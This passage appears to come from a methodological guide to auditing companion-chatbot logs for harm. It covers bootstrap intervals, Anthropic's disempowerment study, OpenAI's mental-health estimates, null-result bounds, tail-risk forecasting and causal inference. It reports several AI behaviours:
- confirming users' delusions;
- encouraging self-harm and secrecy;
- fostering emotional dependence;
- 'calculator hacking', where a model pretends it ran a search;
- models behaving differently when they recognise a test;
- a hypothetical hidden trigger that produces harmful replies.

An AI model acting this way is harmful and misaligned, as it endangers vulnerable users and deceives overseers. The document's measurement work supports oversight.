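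The calculations above treat conversations as independent, but a person who chats with the bot every night may supply several harmful ones. A method called the cluster bootstrap allows for this. The auditor draws users at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has drawn as many as the sample contains. It recalculates the rate from all their conversations, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If a handful of users account for most of the harm, the rate will vary widely with how often they are drawn, and the interval will be wide.

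### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic published an estimate of this kind on a much larger scale in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper studies disempowerment, which it says happens when someone's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

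A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they rated from none to severe. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It has severe potential for action distortion if the user hands over decisions to Claude across many areas of life. They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment worse, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.

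Disempowerment counted as actualised when the conversation contained signs that it had happened. One group of users came to believe conspiracy theories and appeared to act on those beliefs, for instance by ending relationships. Others sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it.

The analysis ran on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having staff read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated these and looked for signs of actualised disempowerment in those it rated moderate or severe.

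| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%) |
| Actualised distortion of value judgements | None detected |

Rates differed widely between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic. A companion chatbot's users presumably talk far more about relationships than about software, so its overall rate could be much higher than Claude's even if it gave identical replies.

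The intervals in the table are too narrow because they don't account for Opus's mistakes. A rate of 0.048% is about 720 conversations, and its interval is roughly what chance variation in a count of 720 would produce on its own. The regulator's interval would also be too narrow if it ignored the annotator's errors.

Sharma and colleagues validated their classifiers, but the results can't be used to correct the published rates. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. An error of one level matters a great deal when the published figure counts only severe cases. The paper's analysis of reality distortion draws on about 7,200 conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe, of which roughly 1,140 must have been rated severe. If Opus rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations severe, about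 670 of those 1,140 would really be moderate.

The validation conversations also came from a different source, chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the sample deliberately included extra severe cases. Sharma and colleagues tested the Haiku filter on 5,000 rated chats too, and it wrongly removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe signs of any kind. But it kept 22% of the rated chats and only 7% of ordinary ones, so the two sets clearly differ and the 12% figure may not hold for ordinary traffic.

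For the actualised cases, Sharma and colleagues refined the classifier's instructions on a handful of real examples and reasoned that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones. That is weak support for a figure as small as 0.048%. They think the figure is probably too low, since users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but there may also be false alarms, and nobody knows which are more numerous. They also warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

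In the same study, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up from users than the average conversation, for all three kinds. So did those with actualised reality distortion, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false. Conversations with actualised distortion of actions or value judgements were rated worse than average, which is expected because the signs of it include regret. A provider that looked for harm only among badly rated conversations would miss much of what this study found. But ratings apply to whole conversations and only some users give them, so the result doesn't show that people liked the harmful replies in particular.

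Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and its models did the rating. The company published unflattering results and the instructions it gave the models. Another provider could apply those instructions to its own logs. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the 0.048% figure, because the company keeps the conversations private, as it does for Clio's other results.

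### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives most of its estimates per user instead of per conversation, and adds a second figure per message:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

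The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a person, while all of that person's other messages that week add to the total number of messages. The two figures in the suicide row also use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, and the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

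A company wanting to reassure people could quote 0.01%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* instead multiplied the weekly shares by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users to get about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Measuring over a week also affects the estimate. The share over a year will be similar if the same people show these signs every week, but much higher if they are mostly different people.

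OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion are close, but they measure different things. OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell, whatever ChatGPT said to them. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs. Neither figure is comparable with the 15.5% of user messages that showed delusional thinking among Moore and colleagues' 19 harmed users.

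OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false alarms, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it doesn't publish its sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell whether the figures include a correction or how large one should be. It also warns that its estimates may change materially and that future ones may not be comparable.

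For an audit of harm, the bigger gap is that OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT's replies to real users about suicide and self-harm fall short of its standards. It estimates that an update cut such replies by 65%, but doesn't give the rate before or after. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had received such a reply, that would be 12,000 people a week, and 10% would be 120,000. OpenAI does report that the new model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations, up from 77%, but it chose difficult conversations and says the error rates don't represent average traffic.

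### Comparing versions, dates and groups

A difference between two rates is harder to establish than either rate, because the errors in both affect it. Suppose the provider released a new version halfway through the period the regulator sampled, and reviewers confirmed about 100 harmful conversations before the release and about 100 after it. Chance alone could produce a gap of 28 between two such counts, so the regulator would have no good reason to think that a drop from 110 to 90 was an improvement.

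Annotator errors can also look like real differences between groups or model versions. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful among both adults and under-18s, but under-18s joke about dying more often, so the annotator's specificity is 0.985 for them and 0.99 for adults. It will flag 1.59% of under-18s' conversations and 1.09% of adults'. The chatbot would appear to harm under-18s more often, even though the true rates are equal. The regulator therefore has to validate the annotator separately for each group and each model version, since a new model may write in a style that the annotator misreads.

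Correcting each side of a comparison separately may leave too much uncertainty for a conclusion. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for one of its comparisons between experimental conditions, the interval for the difference included zero. In another comparison, changing seven of the 600 labels would have made the difference disappear. An auditor can run the same check by calculating how many disputed codes would have to be reversed for the finding to disappear.

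The denominator can even reverse a comparison. Suppose reviewers have found all 200 harmful conversations, and the ages break down like this:

| | Under 18 | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Conversations with a disclosure | 400 | 600 |
| Harmful conversations | 50 | 150 |
| Harmful share of all conversations | 0.125% | 0.094% |
| Harmful share of disclosures | 12.5% | 25% |

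Children seem to fare worse than adults when harm is counted per conversation, although the gap is small enough to be chance. For each disclosure of self-harm, however, the chatbot responds harmfully to adults twice as often, and that gap is too large to attribute to chance. Children meet more harm per conversation only because they disclose self-harm more often. A parent deciding whether to allow the app might care about the rate per conversation, but a claim that the chatbot treats children's disclosures worse depends on the rate per disclosure. The regulator should choose which rate to use before it sees the results.

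Trends over time are harder to interpret because the users change as well as the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Readers could easily mistake this timing for proof that the new models were more harmful.

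Sharma and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. They found that people had started discussing riskier topics, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. Signs of vulnerability among users increased too. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The rise also took several months, while a change caused only by the new models should have been more abrupt.

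Better models could even have raised the rate by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 have potential for disempowerment and 500 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code. If a new model reduces those complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, users rate only 700 conversations. The share with potential for disempowerment then rises from 3% to 4.3%, although the model treats vulnerable people no differently.

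The regulator's random sample avoids the problem of who chooses to rate a conversation, but users and their topics can still change from month to month. The regulator can reduce this problem by comparing versions in use during the same weeks, though people who pay for the newest model may still differ from those on the free one. The best evidence would come from the provider's own experiments. Companies often test a new version by assigning it to some users at random, and if the log records who received which version, the regulator can compare the two groups as it would in a trial. It should ask for those assignments along with the conversations, because nobody can reconstruct them from the text.

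## Interpreting an audit that finds no harm

The regulator's 200 harmful conversations involved encouragement, secrecy or isolation. Suppose the regulator also searched for a worse harm, the chatbot helping a user plan a suicide. Reviewers read everything the annotator flagged for this and confirmed none of it, so false alarms are not a concern. The sample limits how common the behaviour could have been, but it can't establish the company's preferred claim that its chatbot never does this.

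### The rule of three

If a share $p$ of all conversations are cases, the chance that $n$ random conversations include none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a count of zero would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug safety researchers use it when no case of a suspected side effect appears in a trial. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

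With 200,000 conversations, the bound is 1.5 in 100,000. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses a tenth of the cases, which raises the bound to $3/(0.90 \times 200{,}000)$, or about 1.7 in 100,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, this bound is equivalent to about 167 cases a day. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't rule out 167 at the usual level of confidence.

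The annotator's 0.90 detection rate is doubtful, because the regulator measured it on other harms and has no real cases of this one to test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The regulator could write test cases, or take them from complaints, and mix them into the sample to see what share the annotator catches. If it catches only 30%, the bound rises to 5 in 100,000.

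The bound is also much weaker for the people most at risk. Only 1,000 of the conversations contain a disclosure of self-harm, so the upper bound among disclosures is 0.3%. For the 400 disclosures by under-18s, it is 0.75%. The regulator could truthfully write in a press release that it found no cases in 200,000 conversations, and few readers would guess that the rate could be as high as 0.75% for under-18s who disclose self-harm.

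Auditors who don't know what they are looking for need more than one case to notice a harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues audited about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.00043% on the rate of any new kind, but they claimed only that none occurred at a rate of 0.00286% or more. They assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. A behaviour at the 0.00286% rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

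This is a careful way to state a null result, though it depends on the audit detecting anything that appears ten times. The sample also left out ChatGPT's temporary chats, where users might be more likely to discuss things they want to hide.

### Inputs nobody sent

The rate that the regulator measures is an average over whatever users happened to write. If $D(x)$ is the share of conversations with input $x$, and $q(x)$ is the chance that the chatbot responds to it harmfully, the rate is

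$$r = \sum_x D(x)\,q(x)$$

Even when $r$ is very low, $q(x)$ can be 1 for some rare inputs. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains an input that always triggers a harmful reply. The chance that the regulator's sample includes at least one such conversation is $1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{200{,}000}$, or about 2%.

Suppose two companion chatbots give the same replies to the same messages, except that the second tells users to hurt themselves if they mention a particular song. If nobody mentioned the song during the audit period, an auditor can't tell from the records which chatbot produced them. An auditor who could query the chatbots would find the difference by asking about the song, but only if they thought to ask. Finding a trigger or objective that somebody has deliberately hidden usually takes other methods.

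Even for inputs that users did send, a log contains only one of the replies the model might have written. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable reply to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

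Some of those hits may be mistakes by the language model that judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm at least once. But the share was only 17.9% for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's errors probably don't explain most of the result.

A harmless reply in the regulator's sample is also weak evidence about how the model will answer a slightly different wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rephrasing most likely to produce one.

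### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a small test. They used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a model refuses every request in a test, some requests will have had a much higher chance of succeeding than others.

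The method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keeps the ten highest scores in the test. It then plots these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in $10^6$ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in $10^4$ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the chance for the worst query will be about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and one in 60 among 100,000.

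When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these forecasts concerned a specific sentence or keyword, because calculating a model's probability of writing a given text takes little computing power. Forecasting harmful answers in general would require sampling many replies to each query.

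The regulator can't use this method on its records. A log shows whether a reply was harmful but not how likely a harmful reply was, so a clean sample provides 200,000 zeros and no highest scores to plot. The regulator would need to send each query to the model many times or obtain the model's output probabilities.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed, but their method requires the model's weights. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample $k$ replies from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration:

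$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions would write reply $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 100 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The tests covered single replies, not the months of conversation that a companion chatbot may have with one user.

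*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers still rarer events, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. It also proposes a way to score forecasts so that a method gets a finite penalty for wrongly estimating a probability of exactly zero.

### After the audit period

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Anyone who relies on a null result makes the same assumption, and also assumes that the system hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues measured how often successive ChatGPT models produced several kinds of disallowed content in real use. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

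| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

An audit of 200,000 replies from GPT-5 would probably have found no extremist content, but the same audit of GPT-5.4 would have found about nine cases. The rate for emotional reliance, which matters more for a companion chatbot, rose from about 13 to 32 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

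The self-harm row partly fills a gap in OpenAI's 2025 estimates, which did not include the rate of bad replies on the subject. But the row gives bad replies as a share of all replies, so it doesn't measure how often people in crisis received one.

Rates can also shift while the model's name stays the same. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, possibly because OpenAI updated system prompts and other settings during the deployment. Users change too. If the companion app had admitted only adults during the audit period and then opened to teenagers, the regulator's result would be weak evidence about the new users.

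Auditors who find no harm should therefore state the dates and model versions their audit covers and give a separate upper bound for each version. If the provider released a new model in the last week of the period and only 10,000 of the sampled conversations were with that model, its bound is 30 in 100,000, not 1.5.

### The case for real conversations

Unseen inputs matter less when the concern is about harm in ordinary use. For example, the second chatbot's flaw harms no one if no user ever mentions the song.

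Test prompts can also produce a false null result by missing harms that occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of real messages that caused earlier models to misbehave. All four models in the table scored 0.0% for extremism on this set, so the tests did not reveal that extremist replies were becoming more common in real use.

Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with an old model, removes the last reply and has a new model write another. In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. But across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

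The simulation's estimates of actual rates varied in accuracy. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2.

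Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test suite. The regulator's records don't have this problem because they come from people using the app.

Outside auditors who can query a model can run a similar simulation with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did this with WildChat, and their estimates were on average within roughly a factor of three of the real ChatGPT rates. About two-thirds of their WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so estimates for a companion chatbot might be much less accurate.

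Ordinary conversations are a poor place to look for behaviour that could cause a catastrophe in a single occurrence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that adversarial testing remains necessary for such risks.

### Getting more from a null result

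A larger random sample lowers the bound in proportion to its size. If the harm occurs mainly in one kind of conversation, however, the regulator gains more by collecting extra conversations of that kind. The provider's 20 million conversations should include about 100,000 disclosures of self-harm. Suppose the regulator had asked for 50,000 of those and 150,000 other conversations, and had still found no cases. Leaving aside the annotator's misses, the bounds would compare like this:

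| | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures examined | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Upper bound among disclosures | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| Upper bound for all conversations | 1.5 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

The bound for disclosures becomes 50 times tighter. The overall bound gets slightly worse, because the regulator has examined fewer of the other conversations, which could also contain harm. Some of those conversations will be disclosures in slang that the provider's search missed. The regulator should therefore keep a substantial random sample of the other conversations. Within it, the regulator could oversample other risky topics, such as relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment.

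Records from a longer period include more unusual inputs and cover more events, such as exams and holidays, that may change what users talk about. With 2 million conversations instead of 200,000, the chance of including the one-in-10-million trigger rises from 2% to 18%. But a longer period is also more likely to span several versions of the chatbot, and a low average rate of harm could hide one bad version that ran for two weeks.

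Complaints are a useful second source because a single authentic one disproves the claim that something never happens. If the regulator confirms one case from the audit period through a complaint and finds none in its sample, it can put the rate between one in 20 million and about 1.7 in 100,000, but it shouldn't present the upper figure as an estimate. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects discovered only after a medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance is that companies should use the rule of three instead of calculating a frequency from voluntary reports, even though the rule can overstate how common a side effect is.

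A confirmed complaint also gives the regulator something specific to search for in the provider's full logs. An absence of complaints is much less informative, particularly for this harm, because a user whom the chatbot helped plan a suicide may have died, and the family may not know the conversation exists.

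## Deciding whether the system caused the harm

Suppose a family finds such a conversation and the regulator confirms that it is authentic. The log proves that the chatbot helped the user plan a suicide, but it doesn't establish whether the conversation changed what the user did, or which part of the system produced the reply: the trained model, the system prompt, the stored memory or an instruction from the user. An auditor can answer either question without the other. For example, a careless line in the system prompt may explain a cruel reply that did not change what the user did.

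### A cohort of 5,000 users

Suppose the regulator obtains the full histories of 5,000 users who disclosed self-harm to the companion chatbot, and a health authority links them to hospital records for the following six months. Of these users, 500 received at least one reply that encouraged self-harm.

| | Users | Later in hospital for self-harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an encouraging reply | 500 | 50 | 10% |
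| Received none | 4,500 | 180 | 4% |

The first group's risk is 2.5 times the second's. At the second group's rate only 20 of the 500 would have gone to hospital, so the replies seem to have put 30 people there. But the result changes when the regulator divides the users by how severe their self-harm was before the reply:

| Severity beforehand | Received an encouraging reply | Received none |
|---|---|---|
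| Severe | 48 of 400 (12%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Mild | 2 of 100 (2%) | 72 of 3,600 (2%) |

Within each row, the hospitalization rate is the same whether or not the chatbot encouraged the user. But severe users make up 80% of the people who received encouragement and 20% of the rest, and they go to hospital six times as often as other users. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here severity, makes both the supposed cause and the outcome more likely.

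The severity of a person's problems could plausibly lead to bad replies. People in serious trouble probably mention self-harm more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to answer badly. Their conversations may also run longer. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

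To adjust for severity, the regulator calculates how many of the 500 would have gone to hospital at the rates of similar users who received no encouragement. If $n_s$ is the number of encouraged users at severity $s$, and $r_s$ is the hospital rate among the others at that severity, the expected number is

$$E = \sum_s n_s r_s = 400 \times 0.12 + 100 \times 0.02 = 50$$

That is exactly the number observed, but the match doesn't prove that the replies were harmless. The estimate for severe users has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so up to 15 of the 400 could have gone to hospital because of the chatbot without the comparison detecting it.

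The period used to rate severity matters too. If the regulator rates severity from a user's whole history, someone who arrived with mild problems and got much worse after weeks of encouragement will count as severe. Adjusting for severity would then hide the harm the regulator was looking for.

Causation can also run backwards. A user may deteriorate in the first week, write darker messages in the second, receive an encouraging reply in the third and go to hospital in the fourth. The reply precedes the hospital stay but results from the deterioration.

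### What the log leaves out

The regulator could adjust for severity only because the invented data included it. A real log contains what users chose to tell the chatbot, which may not include an earlier hospital stay, a diagnosis, a change of medication or bullying at school. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. They write that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

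A rough measure of severity removes only part of the confounding. Suppose an LLM annotator rates severity from the messages and is right about 80% of both severe and mild users. The same 5,000 people would then look like this:

| Severity according to the log | Received an encouraging reply | Received none |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 39 of 340 (11%) | 101 of 1,440 (7%) |
| Mild | 11 of 160 (7%) | 79 of 3,060 (3%) |

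The expected number of hospital stays among the encouraged users is now 28 instead of 50, so a chatbot that had no effect on anyone would appear to raise the risk by 80%, even after the regulator adjusted for severity.

If nobody can measure a missing factor, the regulator can at least calculate how strong it would need to be. Epidemiologists use a figure called the E-value, which depends on the relative risk $RR$:

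$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

The E-value for a relative risk of 2.5 is about 4.4. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be at least 4.4 times as common among users who received encouragement and multiply the risk of a hospital stay by at least 4.4, or be weaker on one count and stronger on the other. Severity is strong enough, because high severity is four times as common among encouraged users and multiplies the risk by six. Past self-harm strongly predicts future self-harm, so the regulator shouldn't rule out a hidden factor this strong.

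Choosing the outcome needs as much care as rating severity. A chatbot that urges secrecy might keep users out of hospital while their injuries get worse, and one that urges users to seek help might send more of them there. Harm can also occur without any encouraging reply. Morrin and colleagues describe users who lose sleep, withdraw from other people and use a chatbot compulsively, even though the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. In the invented cohort, these users would be in the comparison group and make the encouraging replies look less harmful than they were.

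### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Their regression predicted the logarithm of the number of messages still to come, holding constant the message's relative position in the conversation. The obvious reading is that romance keeps people talking, but there are several others:

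- People who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk for longer and declare their love.
- Some of the 19 users may simply do more of both. Moore and colleagues allowed for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated their margins of error, but that doesn't remove differences between people from the estimate itself.
- The activity may explain both. Several participants engaged in romantic role-play, which may take more messages than asking for a recipe.
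- The user may be leading. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages.
- A bad night, a break-up or a lonely weekend may produce both the romance and the hours of conversation.

Adjusting for position adds another problem. If relative position means the fraction of the conversation already over, a message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. Comparing how many messages follow at the same relative position is therefore the same as comparing total conversation lengths. The regression could find the same doubling even if every romantic message came in the last few minutes of a conversation that was already long.

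Moore and colleagues say in their abstract that such messages "could promote or result from" over-engagement. Later they go further and suggest that chatbots' tactics may be leading to excessive use. Their logs could support a somewhat better test, which would compare conversations by the same user to see whether people were more likely to continue after the chatbot's first romantic message than after an equal number of ordinary ones. The result could still be affected by whether the user was having a bad night.

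### Sudden changes of model

Confounding is less of a problem when something unrelated to users' health changes the replies they get. A company that replaces its model on a particular day creates a natural experiment, since users' conditions don't all worsen or improve overnight. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026 is a candidate. Critics had found that model overly agreeable, according to IBTimes UK.

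Suppose the companion app replaces its model, and the share of users admitted to hospital within six months of disclosing self-harm falls from 4.6% to 3.9%. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so the regulator compares it with a rival app that kept its model, where the share fell from 4.4% to 4.1%. Subtracting one change from the other leaves a fall of 0.4 percentage points that the new model might explain. With 5,000 users in each of the four groups, the margin of error is 1.1 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a small increase. The regulator would need nearly 40,000 users in each group for a 0.4-point fall to exceed the margin of error.

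This method assumes that the two apps would otherwise have followed the same trend. A popular model's removal may break that assumption, because users who loved it may grieve or move to another service. Hospital stays could rise for a month even if the old model was more harmful.

The provider's own randomised tests of new versions avoid most of these problems. Suppose the older version gives an encouraging reply to 10% of users who disclose self-harm and the newer one to 4%, and that 4.6% and 4.3% of the two groups later go to hospital. If the versions affect hospital stays only through these replies, the regulator can divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure:

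$$\frac{4.6\% - 4.3\%}{10\% - 4\%} = 5\%$$

An encouraging reply would then raise a user's risk by about 5 percentage points, at least among users who would get one from the older version but not the newer. The assumption is doubtful because a new version usually changes other behavior too, such as how often it refers people to a crisis line. But the 0.3-point difference between the versions doesn't depend on that assumption.

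A regulator can use either method without sending the chatbot anything, but both need outcome data from outside the logs. To collect these data, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected episodes, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records.

### A randomised trial

In a trial, researchers decide who gets which chatbot. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

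People assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent on it. Because the assignment was random, the topics are a plausible cause of these differences.

The trial's best-known result is much weaker evidence about cause. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. This part of the trial therefore has the same weakness as the regulator's cohort. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT left people lonelier than not using it.

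A trial of this size can't measure rare harms either. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be one or two of the 981 participants. A larger trial of encouraging replies would be unethical because it would have to send them to people at risk. Researchers could instead randomly give some users a safeguard that they expect to help. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised, low-risk experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is or how it ends a conversation. These would measure how certain people feel of their beliefs, how strongly they want to continue the conversation and how they sleep that night. These are weaker outcomes than a hospital stay, but many more people will show a change in them.

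### Simulated users

Researchers can expose a simulated user to replies that no one should send to a person at risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in Nature Medicine, describes SIM-VAIL, a system in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and talks to the chatbot being tested. The simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or making the chatbot its main emotional support. This gives 30 scenarios, each lasting at most ten turns.

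The simulated user must never reveal its aim or ask for explicit methods of self-harm. In one scenario, a depressed user keeps playing down suicidal thoughts as ordinary stress, to test whether the chatbot agrees that no help is needed. Another model then scores the chatbot on 13 mental-health scales from 1 to 10. On the self-harm scale, 1 means the chatbot discouraged self-harm and promoted safety, and 10 means it endorsed self-harm or repeatedly failed to respond to signs of serious risk. The framework also includes simulated control users and a validation study with clinicians.

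Because the auditor decides how vulnerable each user is, differences in vulnerability can't confound a comparison between chatbots. If one chatbot scores worse than another with the same 30 users, the chatbot caused the difference.

SIM-VAIL also includes a "counterfactual intervention analysis" that uses rewritten replies. In this kind of analysis, the auditor keeps a conversation up to a chosen point, replaces the chatbot's next reply with a safer one and lets both versions continue. The two versions are identical before that reply, so a consistent difference afterwards comes from the reply. Auditors can't make this comparison using only logs of real conversations.

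The comparison can show that a reply changes the course of a conversation, but it can't show effects on a person's life outside the conversation, because the user is simulated. If the user's next message expresses despair, that is a language model's guess about what a distressed person would write. The model is also instructed to keep pursuing the simulated user's aim, so it may continue to seek approval for staying in bed after a good reply that would have persuaded a real person to call a friend. In that respect, the method may underestimate how much replies matter.

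### Which part produced the reply

An auditor who can change the parts of a system separately can run the same conversation with and without each one. Take the reply in the parent's screenshot, "I'm proud of you. Let's keep it between us." Suppose the regulator persuades the provider to let it resend the conversation 50 times in each of four set-ups, and counts the replies that encourage secrecy:

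| | Stored memory on | Stored memory off |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt on | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| System prompt off | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

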